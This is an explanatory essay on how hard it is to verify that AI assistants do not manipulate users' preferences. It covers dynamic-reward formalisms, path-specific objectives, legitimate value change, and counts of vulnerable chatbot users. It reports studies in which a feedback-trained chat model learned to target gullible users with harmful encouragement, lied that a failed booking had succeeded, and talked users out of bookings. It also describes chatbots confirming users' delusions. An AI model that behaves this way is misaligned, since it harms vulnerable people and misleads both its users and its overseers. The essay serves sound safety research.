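The model's own estimates matter more to a verifier. The model estimated the unpenalised recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice the true 3.36, but was close for the penalised one, at 15.15 against 15.52. It also estimated the unpenalised recommender's distance from natural shifts at 5.01, when the true distance was 8.23. With a limit of 6 on this distance, a verifier using the model would have certified the recommender that manipulated its users. The model still ranked the penalised recommender well above the unpenalised one, so a verifier could use it to choose between the two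 designs, but not to show that either keeps within a limit.

### Where the method breaks

Carroll and colleagues assume a choice model because, they argue, hidden preferences and the rules by which they change are too hard to infer from clicks alone. They tested what happens when the assumed model is wrong by giving the network incorrect values of $\beta$, which describes how consistently users choose. The network's estimates of users' next preferences remained about as good as the best possible inference with the true rules. Larger errors in $\beta$ made the results worse, but they also made the network worse at predicting choices. A developer can therefore compare predictions with real choices and discard choice models that predict them badly.

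The formula was still correct in this test, though it would be wrong for people who click on things they don't value. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicks because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, so no network trained on those records can tell them apart. Carroll and colleagues also note that different beliefs about a user's preferences can imply the same choices, in which case better predictions of choices don't show which belief is right.

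A new recommender also produces histories unlike those in the training data. Carroll and colleagues hope that a real platform's records, collected under many different recommenders, will be varied enough. Their simulated records gave the network plenty of evidence about natural shifts, because half of them came from a policy that showed the random recommender's slate 80% of the time. A commercial platform has little reason to show people random content, so natural shifts may be the ones its records cover least.

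Finally, the estimates have no error bound. The published standard errors are all below 0.1, but they reflect only the variation between simulated runs. The gap between the estimated score of 7.17 and the true score of 3.36 is at least 38 times as large as any of these errors. Carroll and colleagues could calculate this gap because they had written the true rules. The savings provider could not calculate it, so it would have no value of $\eta$ to put into a proof.

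### Data from real users

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) fits a choice model to Netflix data to estimate how much engagement a title adds, by simulating the platform without it. The model accounts for how recommendations influence what people watch, which a developer could otherwise mistake for taste. This goes further than applying a formula only to simulated users. However, the simulations predict what people would watch but don't predict how their tastes would change. The baseline model also can't make predictions for new titles, because it learns each title's characteristics from past choices. The same limitation would apply to every text from an assistant that writes a new one for each reader.

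Changes in viewing are also ambiguous. People whose tastes have stayed the same may watch different things because the system has updated its model of them and now shows them other titles.

Researchers can avoid the choice model by asking people what they want. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, had participants choose whether to discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one. After five minutes with the AI, people were more willing to choose it again, whether or not they had originally wanted it. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. Their stated preferences for discussing personal matters shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. This is direct evidence that chat assistants can change stated preferences,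 but it doesn't separate a change in what people want from a change in what they believe. Someone who discovers that an AI is a better listener than they expected may choose it again even though what they want hasn't changed.

Chat records alone are weaker evidence. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examines about 140,000 conversations from some 8,000 users and finds that people's first interactions with a chatbot strongly influence how they use it later. Without random assignment, it's hard to tell how much of this pattern comes from the early conversations rather than from existing differences between users.

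The natural path has also become easier to measure. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of whether AI systems can keep up with changing preferences, includes a survey of 160 people, who answered questions seven times over 13 weeks. About 17.5% of life events changed their preferences (uncertainty range 13.2% to 21.9%). Changes often come in groups. A new job, for example, can alter someone's commute and financial priorities at once. A random news feed does not capture such events. If a saver gets a pay rise and starts to prefer the riskier fund, a verifier whose baseline leaves out the pay rise would wrongly attribute the change to the assistant.

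A control group accounts for this better, because its members also change jobs and get pay rises. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares people who spent three weeks talking to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI with people who used none. The group without AI gives a measurement of natural shifts, but only as an average.

Theory for chat assistants has advanced further than estimation. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) observes that most metrics and modelling techniques for language models still don't allow for changing preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) does, and it replaces the penalty with limits on how far a user's preferences may diverge from the path they would take under a baseline policy, both at each step and in total. It also separates the assistant's actions from the way the interface presents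 them, so that a limit can cover both. This is closer to what a verifier needs, but Kanwal and Tran present no data, and the problem of Alice and Bob remains because the limits apply to preferences that the system must infer from behaviour and language.

A large trial suggests that a single preference vector may be the wrong way to describe a chat user's preferences. In Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the chatbot's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought or avoided a relationship with the user. Users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.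 Yet users of the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder than the others when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also reported stronger intentions to seek AI companionship.

These users wanted to use the chatbot more even though they enjoyed it less. Carroll and colleagues' choice model assumes that people pick what they value, so growing use would count as a growing preference. The model might even rate the chatbot as satisfying these users better. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their "preferences" describe behaviour in the moment and don't capture what people want in the long term.

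Trials like this one do provide error bars. Averaged over the month, the relationship-seeking versions were 7.40 points more engaging, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.35 to 9.45. The interval applies to the average user of the versions tested. Extending it to another version is risky, because appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking. A developer who had tested only the cold and moderate versions and extrapolated in a straight line would have overestimated attachment to the warmest one.

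## Deciding which changes in a person count as violations

Suppose the savings provider obtains a perfect human model $K$. The verifier can now calculate how much each text changes each user, but it still can't tell which changes the rule should forbid. Clear advice about fund A's fees can change a user as much as manipulation does, and some services, such as maths tutoring and therapy, are meant to change people.

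The verifier therefore also needs a baseline that allows for acceptable change, or a criterion that separates legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

### When the reward function changes with the person

AI researchers often describe a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions a system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The best policy has the highest expected total score. A single fixed reward function can't describe a person who comes to want something else, so Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change with the person. Their "dynamic reward" version of the process has five parts:

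- the states of the world, $s$
- the human states, $h$, which include anything that affects how the person judges what the system does
- the system's outputs, $o$
- a rule giving the probabilities of the next $s$ and $h$, of which $K$ is the part that concerns the person
- a reward function $R_h(s,o,s')$ for each human state

The same step can now have several scores, one for each state the person might judge it from. Judged from a state $h$, the best policy maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t R_h(s_t,o_t,s_{t+1})\right]$. Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous if no policy is best from every state the person could reach.

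In the paper's main example, a system can show a viewer conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing conspiracy theories turns the viewer into a believer, and doing nothing turns them back into a sceptic. The sceptic scores doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100. The believer scores doing nothing at −100 and conspiracy theories at 100.

Suppose the viewer starts as a sceptic and the system has three rounds. Doing nothing scores 30 by the viewer's initial preferences, by their preferences at each moment, and by their final preferences. Showing conspiracy theories every round scores −300 by the initial preferences, 100 by the preferences at each moment (−100 in the first round and 100 in each of the next two), and 300 by the final preferences. It therefore scores higher than doing nothing by the last two measures.

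Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of optimal behaviour.

| Preferences that score each step | Best policy for the sceptical viewer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Do nothing | Can lock people into whatever they wanted at the start |
| Current | Convert | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Convert | Ignores objections from before the change |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Do nothing | Gives up on improving people's natural course, and can still reward harmful influence |
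| Current, but the system may not alter the course of preferences | Do nothing | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Current, looking only one step ahead | Do nothing | Rewards clickbait |
| One set that somebody has privileged | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| All reachable ones, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Do nothing | A single dissenting state can block a useful policy |

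Relying on the viewer's initial preferences looks safe in this example only because the viewer starts as a sceptic. If they start as a believer, the best policy keeps them one, and converts them back if they become a sceptic. Asking for their preferences again later may not help, since a believer will ask to remain a believer.

Scoring by initial preferences also fails to remove the incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. By his initial preferences, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes. Scoring by the preferences he would have had without the system gives the same result.

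Carroll and colleagues say that standard chatbot training from human ratings most resembles using final preferences, because people rate a reply after reading it. A chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by flattering the raters or hiding information from them.

Limiting how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. When outcomes are scored by current preferences, converting the sceptic raises the score only if the system plans at least three rounds ahead. But clickbait gets the next click and loses the user's trust, so a system that plans further ahead has reason to avoid it.

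### Comparing one person's scores across time

Someone could defend using current preferences by saying that conversion is good for the believer if they really gain 100 in every round. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes the two states' scores are on the same scale. If we divide all the believer's scores by 20, doing nothing gives −5 and conspiracy theories give 5. The believer's preferences stay the same, but converting the viewer now scores −90 by current preferences and 15 by final ones. Doing nothing scores 30 by both, so both now favor it over conversion.

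The last row of the table avoids this problem, because each state uses its own scores to compare the policy with inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_t R_h\Bigr] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{inaction}}\Bigl[\sum_t R_h\Bigr] \quad \text{for every reachable } h.$$

Carroll and colleagues call such a policy unambiguously desirable. Of the eight rules, this one is the closest to something a verifier could prove. It could also allow the assistant to explain fund A's lower fees clearly, which the cap of 0.05 in the savings example might forbid. But the explanation breaks the rule if there is even one reachable state in which the user would rather not hear about fees. A sound overapproximation of the reachable states makes this worse, because the user might object in any of the states it adds. In four of Carroll and colleagues' five worked examples, the best policy under this rule is the default.

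They conclude that each of the eight notions either risks rewarding undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful in many settings. A better human model would not help, because they already assume that the reward functions and how they change are fully known.

Another example from Carroll and colleagues suggests why no general formula may be enough. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when she is tired, but once she has exercised, she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. The numbers are the same as in the conspiracy theory example, but many people would side with the sceptic in that case and with the energetic Diana in this one. A rule that uses only states, probabilities and scores can't give both answers. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a more complete description might distinguish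 the cases, but they doubt that developers could include every relevant detail in a real model.

### Removing the incentive to change people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, avoid ranking a person's possible preferences. They call part of a state "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward function for and easy to harm by deliberate action, as a person's political beliefs might be. They train the system so that it gains nothing by changing the delicate part.

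Suppose the provider rewards the assistant for the time users spend reading, and treats their taste for risk as delicate. The arrows show what affects what:

```
Ordinary training
  output         --> useful information --> reading time
  output         --> taste for risk     --> reading time

Path-specific objective
  output         --> useful information --> reading time
  default output --> taste for risk     --> reading time
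```

In ordinary training, the assistant can increase reading time by being useful or by making the user keener on risk. The path-specific objective removes the second route. It scores each output by the reading time it would produce if the user's taste for risk had developed as it would after a default output, such as the neutral page:

$$\text{score}(o)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(s_o,\,z_{\bar o})\right].$$

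Here $r$ is the reading time, $z_{\bar o}$ is the taste for risk after the default output $\bar o$, and $s_o$ is everything else after the real output $o$. Over a longer conversation, the calculation also blocks indirect effects, such as useful information that later changes the user's taste for risk.

Suppose the assistant can choose between three drafts:

| Draft | Change in taste for risk | Real reading time | Score with taste held at the default |
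|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation of fees | None | 5 minutes | 5 |
| Praise for the thrill of trading | Large | 8 minutes | 4 |
| Fees explained through the story of a daring trader | Large | 9 minutes | 6 |

If only the first two drafts are available, ordinary training favours the thrill and the path-specific objective favours the plain explanation. If the trader's story is also available, the path-specific objective favours it, because it would hold the user's attention even if their taste for risk stayed at the default. But the story also makes the user much keener on risk.

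The method therefore removes the system's incentive to change the user but does not limit the change itself. A system has an incentive to control part of the state only if a chain of arrows runs from its output through that part to its reward. Once the chain is cut, the best policy never changes the user's taste for risk to get more reward, though it may still change it as a side effect. By contrast, Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 penalizing recommender systems for some of these shifts, whatever the reason for them.

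Side effects are harmless only if the delicate state is "stable", which Farquhar and colleagues define as unlikely to go wrong unless someone tries to influence it. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. But they also consider a case in which the content that most interests a user happens to be content that would radicalise them. They know of no way to prove that a state is stable.

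Their experiment shows what can happen when it isn't. They used the simulated news service from Krueger and colleagues, in which people become more interested in whatever they see, and treated users' interests as delicate. The path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the drift in interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

The method also lets a system take advantage of changes that have already happened. In another test, a person blocks the short way to an ice cream. The system won't push them into the river to get past, but if they end up there by accident, it takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable, but it could also let the savings assistant exploit a user's existing taste for gambling.

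### What the path-specific objective needs from a human model

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate what the delicate state would have been. The provider could keep the user's taste for risk fixed at its present value, use a simple rule for how such tastes usually drift, or simulate the user under a trustworthy default policy. The simulation is the most principled but needs the most detailed $K$. Even a poor estimate removes the incentive, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the assistant writes. A guarantee about incentives can therefore hold despite errors in $K$ that would invalidate a guarantee about effects.

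The provider still has to estimate how long someone would read the trader's story if they had the taste for risk of someone who had read the neutral page. No real user is in that position. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't determine these path-specific effects, so the provider needs a simulation or further assumptions. It also has to measure users' taste for risk and decide which parts of a person are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

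### Judging how a change came about

Another approach is to judge a change by the process that produced it. In the workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that people's values can change in legitimate or illegitimate ways, and that AI systems should avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening to jazz and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love jazz. They end up with the same taste, but only Daniel directed the process and could have stopped it at any time. Ammann considers this control an important part of what makes a change legitimate, but not all of it. A third person, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a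 recommender system keeps suggesting videos about it. This case is harder because nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley didn't set out to develop the taste either, and the videos may have been habit-forming.

The distance $D(h_T,b_T)$ can be the same for Daniel and Elsa, so a verifier that applies Ammann's criterion has to examine the whole path from $h_0$ to $h_T$. It also needs a human model that includes the cause of each change:

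$$K(h' \mid h,o)=\sum_m K(h',m \mid h,o),$$

where $m$ is the process behind the change, such as weighing a reason, forming a habit or giving in to pressure. Two models can agree on every probability on the left, and therefore predict people equally well, while disagreeing about $m$. The perfect model at the start of this section could lack this information altogether. To represent control, $K$ would also have to predict what would happen if a user tried to stop, including for users who never try.

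Experiments can provide some evidence about $m$. Suppose the assistant persuades people to choose fund A by arguing that its fees are low. Researchers could run the same conversation about an imaginary fund with high fees, changing only the figures. If people move towards that fund just as much, the fees probably weren't what persuaded them. But a verifier would need this kind of evidence for every text the assistant might write.

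*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about training AI on people's moral judgements, which can change over time. Developers should take a change into account if the person's later judgements reflect well-formed preferences, but they might ignore it if the person has stopped considering all the information. To tell these cases apart, developers need to understand what caused the change.

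Critics have found difficult cases for a criterion based on control. One compares some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person might welcome such a change before and after, even though they couldn't interrupt it. Ammann accepts that the criterion would block some good changes, but worries that giving it up would risk much worse ones. Antidepressants are another difficult case because they can change what a person values without any reasoning, yet taking them voluntarily seems legitimate. If the drug then causes a rare reaction that nobody expected, it is less clear that the person's consent covers the result.

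Another critic denies that people's fundamental values should change at all, and says that Ammann is describing a change in how people pursue them. On this view, $K$ would have to separate fundamental values from everything else a person wants. Behaviour alone can't separate the two, for the same reason that it can't separate preferences from mistakes.

### Whose endorsement counts

A verifier could instead accept a change if the person would endorse it, but it is hard to decide whether to ask them before or after the change. *choosing for changing selves i* describes this problem for someone who is deciding whether to become a parent and expects that having a child would change their values. They could decide by their current values or by the ones they would have later.

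If the person has to endorse the change beforehand, $K$ must predict whether they would endorse something they may not yet be able to appreciate. If they can endorse it afterwards, $K$ only needs to predict their later opinion, but then converting someone to conspiracy theories would be justified if they were enthusiastic about the theories afterwards.

Some philosophers appeal to what the person would endorse if they were calm, impartial and fully informed. This excludes the believer's approval if it depends on false information. But nobody has ever been in that state, so no experiment can check what $K$ predicts about it. Different ways of idealising the same person may also give different answers. Critics argue that people still have to choose which idealised version of themselves to trust.

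Keeping people as they are isn't neutral. Ammann imagines George, who asks an AI assistant to help him find a new hobby. If it considers only what he already values, he may never discover something he would have come to love. A verifier that measures distance from his initial preferences would find no violation. Relatedly, Kanwal and Tran note that training AI on a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. They recommend using models from economics and political science that represent preferences in several layers.

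Such a model could record that a saver enjoys taking risks but wants to become more careful. Carroll and colleagues suggest a compatible extension of their framework that would let people score changes in their own reward functions. When opening an account, a saver might approve of learning about fees but object to becoming keener on risk. The verifier could then check the assistant against those instructions without a general theory of which changes are legitimate.

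However, people change their instructions too. Carroll and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and order a burger. If the saver withdraws their objection to risk after a month of conversations, the verifier must decide whether the new instruction counts. Rejecting it could hold the saver to an old preference, while accepting it could reward the assistant for having changed the saver's mind.

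## Vulnerable users and the limits of average guarantees

A provider must decide whom to protect as well as which changes to forbid. Suppose 1,000 customers use the savings assistant. It has no effect on 950 of them, but the other 50 trust it completely, and their chance of choosing fund A rises from 0.50 to 0.90. The average rise is $0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.02$. This is within the limit of 0.05, even though the rise for one customer in twenty is eight times that limit.

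Whether the assistant passes depends on which of four guarantees the provider gives. In the table, $\Delta_i$ is the rise in customer $i$'s chance of choosing fund A, compared with the neutral page.

| Who is covered | Requirement | Does the assistant pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The average user | The average of $\Delta_i$ over all customers is at most 0.05 | Yes |
| Every named subgroup | The average of $\Delta_i$ within each listed group is at most 0.05 | Depends on the list |
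| All but a fraction $\delta$ | The share of customers with $\Delta_i$ above 0.05 is at most $\delta$ | Yes if $\delta$ is 0.05, no if it is 0.01 |
| Every individual | $\Delta_i$ is at most 0.05 for each customer | No |

The requirement in the original notation covers every individual in the class $C$, and $\delta$ is the chance that any one user's conversations break the limit. A guarantee for all but a fraction $\delta$ of users is much weaker, because it can leave out the same people every time. For example, it could leave out the 50 trusting customers every month, since they will probably stay trusting.

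An average guarantee limits how many people can move by a large amount, if nobody moves in the other direction. With an average rise of 0.02, at most 40% of customers can have moved by 0.05 or more, and at most 5% by 0.40 or more. If the assistant also turns some customers away from fund A, their falls offset other customers' rises in the average, and these limits no longer hold.

Subgroup guarantees depend on someone naming the right groups. Suppose 100 of the customers have recently lost a partner, and 40 of the 50 trusting customers are among them. The average rise in this group is 0.16, so the assistant fails if the group is on the list. If the provider lists only age bands and the 50 are spread evenly across them, the average rise in every band is 0.02. The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities names age, disability and social or economic situation, but a very trusting customer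 may fit none of these. Researchers can also check only the groups they recruit. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, ran their experiments with people in the US, the UK and India. Longer lists make each group smaller, and in a group of 50 people the standard error of the share choosing A is about 0.07, which is larger than the limit itself.

### Training that finds the vulnerable minority

A developer can unintentionally produce an assistant that influences only a small minority of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) were the first to demonstrate this clearly, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had it talk to other language models, which played users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. To approximate thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback,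 they retrained the model using the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative ones. They repeated the whole process until ratings stopped rising.

When harmful replies could win over every user, the model learned to give such replies within a few rounds of training. In therapy-style conversations, it came to encourage whatever the user wanted to do. It told a pharmacist with a lottery habit that her plan to sell medicine from the pharmacy was clever, and advised her on how to avoid being caught. In another setting, it told users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had returned an error.

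Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for this, so Williams and colleagues then divided the therapy users into two kinds. "Gameable" users, whose background notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. The other users, whose notes implied that they were independent, rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising the rest appropriately. Training favours this outcome because the model earns more reward by treating the two kinds of user differently than by treating everybody the same.

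The model also learned to target gameable users without the word "gullible". In follow-up tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the model learned to target users faster than before. In another test, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by what they said later. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

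Such mistakes should matter more when gameable users are rare. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much reward from a gameable user as it loses from anyone else. If 2% of users are gameable, the prior odds are 1 to 49, so harmful replies increase expected reward only when the cues are more than 49 times as likely to come from a gameable user as from another user. Notes about a user's character can be that informative, but a single message often isn't.

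Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. One was to mix in data from standard safety training. Even at 75% of the training data, this did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, though it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The other was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. Filtering often helped, though no version of it worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether the weather was right for the trip, and the filter detected this harm less reliably.

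The public tests also missed the targeting. A model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as it had before training, because those tests contain nothing that marks a user as gameable. A developer can look for the targeting by sampling conversations like the ones used in training, but an outside tester usually doesn't have them.

Williams and colleagues simulated all of these users and wrote the vulnerability into them. The experiment therefore shows what training does when such users exist, but does not estimate how many there are. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the results are not limited to one model.

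Later work has studied the same incentive with real people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined Claude.ai conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among conversations with user feedback, these got a thumbs-up more often than average. They also found that a preference model, which scores replies during training, sometimes favoured the replies with more potential for distortion, even though it had been trained to value helpful, honest and harmless answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread incorrect information to everyone else.

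These studies don't show that any current model has learned to target vulnerable people, but a developer can't easily rule it out with a general test. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) finds that frontier models rank differently on manipulation from one task to another, so the least manipulative model in a sales test may not be the safest one for bereaved savers.

### How many users are in crisis

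Real users in crisis are a small share of a very large population. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users around then, so the estimates correspond to 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. These estimates include users whether or not ChatGPT contributed to their condition.

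To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of what such conversations look like, had outside clinicians review them, and used a system that flags matching conversations. It calls the results an initial analysis that may change materially, because false alarms are a serious problem when the condition is rare. Suppose 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The apparent rate would be 0.16%, more than twice the true rate of 0.07%.

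Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, using one language model to screen out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one to grade the rest. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. In 0.076% of conversations, there was severe potential for the user to form distorted beliefs, for example because the assistant had confirmed a delusion. In 0.048%, there was evidence that such a distortion had occurred, for example that the user had acted on a false belief. These rates aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, which are percentages of weekly active users rather than of conversations.

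The potential for distortion rose with the user's vulnerability and varied by topic. It was moderate or severe in under 1% of conversations about software development and about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. Software accounted for around 40% of use, so the overall average mostly describes people at little risk. The grades are approximate. Over 95% of them were within one level of a human rater's, but the scale has only four levels, and a grader that confused "moderate" with "severe" would still do well on that measure. The link with vulnerability is a correlation, and it may partly reflect distorted beliefs that people in crisis bring to the conversation.

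Medical records give a much smaller number. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases, and to have brought on new symptoms in someone previously healthy in only three. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher proportion than among psychotic patients who had used AI for ordinary purposes.

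The 0.013% that Bergson and colleagues report measures something different from OpenAI's estimates, although they say the two converge. OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms in a single week, whatever the cause. The Vanderbilt study counted patients over more than three years, and only if a clinician had written down that a chatbot made things worse. Clinicians who never asked about chatbots would have missed cases, which Bergson and colleagues acknowledge as a source of bias.

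A Danish study has the same weakness. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients' records, which found mainly worsened delusions, but also possible worsening of mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. According to Futurism, 181 notes mentioned chatbots, and the researchers judged that chatbot use had worsened symptoms in dozens of patients.

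*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" isn't an established diagnosis and that the existing evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The case in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. A substance induced the patient's mania, and the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice, but nobody can observe how he would have fared that week without the chatbot.

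Newer models seem to behave better on average. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that its recent models followed safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of failure, 39% of 50-reply conversations would contain at least one failure. Failures probably cluster in particular conversations instead, so most users see none and a few see many.

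### Why a trial cannot count the people harmed

A randomised trial solves part of the problem, because the control group shows what would have happened on average without the assistant. Suppose 12% of customers who use the assistant end up in a fund that is wrong for them, compared with 10% of those who read the neutral page. The average effect is an increase of 2 percentage points, but we can't work out from that figure alone how many customers the assistant harmed.

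Let $b$ be the share who would choose badly either way, $f$ the share who would choose badly only with the assistant, and $g$ the share who would choose badly only with the page. The trial gives two equations:

$$b+g=0.10, \qquad b+f=0.12.$$

So $f = 0.12 - b$, and $b$ can be anything from 0 to 0.10. The share harmed by the assistant is therefore between 2% and 12%.

| | Bad choice either way | Only with the assistant | Only with the page | Good choice either way |
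|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest harmed | 10% | 2% | 0% | 88% |
| Most harmed | 0% | 12% | 10% | 78% |

Both populations produce exactly the same trial results, however many people take part. With $p_0$ for the rate of bad outcomes among controls and $p_1$ for the rate among users of the assistant, the general formula is

$$\max(0,\,p_1-p_0) \le f \le \min(p_1,\,1-p_0).$$

In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) calls $f$ the fraction negatively affected and proves that no method can narrow these bounds without more information about the people in the trial. Even with that information, the data determine $f$ exactly only in degenerate cases, such as when everyone with the same recorded characteristics has the same outcome under one of the two treatments.

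For the original savings example, the bounds are almost useless. If 50% choose fund A after reading the page and 52% after using the assistant, the assistant may have switched anywhere from 2% to 50% of customers to fund A.

Kallus shows that recorded characteristics can tighten the bounds. Suppose a questionnaire identifies a group of 100 among 1,000 customers who would make 90 bad choices with the page and 90 with the assistant. The other 900 make 10 bad choices with the page and 30 with the assistant. At most 10 people in the small group can have been harmed, because only 10 would have chosen well with the page. Between 20 and 30 of the others were harmed, so the range for the share of all customers harmed narrows from 2–12% to 2–4%.

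The extra information can also reveal harm that the average hides. Suppose the rate of bad choices rises from 2% to 18% in half of the customers and falls from 18% to 6% in the other half. The overall rate still rises from 10% to 12%, but the assistant must have harmed at least 16% of the first half, which is 8% of all customers.

Kallus also considers the average effect on the worst-affected share of a population. If the assistant harmed 2% of customers, the risk of a bad choice among the worst-affected 5% rose by an average of 0.40. If it harmed 5% or more, the rise was 1, meaning that everyone in that group would choose badly with the assistant and well without it. The trial with rates of 10% and 12% can't show which figure is right. Giving each customer both versions in turn would help only if the first had no lasting effect, but the provider is worried about lasting effects.

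Rare harms raise a further problem. Suppose 30,000 people use the assistant and none of them suffers a serious crisis. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no cases would be $(1-p)^{30{,}000}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{30{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

So with 95% confidence, the trial shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. For a service with 900 million weekly users, that would still allow up to 90,000 cases.

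The result is far weaker if only vulnerable people are at risk. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, a random sample of 30,000 users would include about 21 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Seeing no harm among 21 people is consistent with a rate as high as 13% in that group. To lower that limit to 1 in 1,000, the trial would need about 3,000 such people, and therefore more than 4 million randomly chosen users. Recruiting vulnerable people directly would require far fewer participants, but it would mean deliberately exposing them to an assistant that might harm them.

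Most kinds of serious crisis also happen to some people who never talk to a chatbot, so some crises should be expected among users even if the chatbot causes none. A study would need about 235,000 people in each group to detect an increase from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 by the usual statistical standards.

### Checking vulnerability before speaking

If the provider could identify the 50 trusting customers in advance, it could show them the neutral page and let everybody else use the assistant. Suppose a detector finds 45 of them. Five of the 1,000 customers are still exposed, so the provider can offer a guarantee for all but 0.5% of its customers. If the detector also wrongly flags 5% of the others, about 48 people lose useful advice. Measuring these error rates requires a separate way to tell who is really vulnerable.

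Even protections based on age, one of the easier characteristics to check, are having problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI began to introduce in August 2026, turns on automatically when OpenAI has age information or estimates that a user is under 18. The non-profit Common Sense Media tested it with more than a dozen accounts and found that it often alerted parents late, or not at all, to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that the alerts can take hours to become active and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media said some of its accounts had been linked long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

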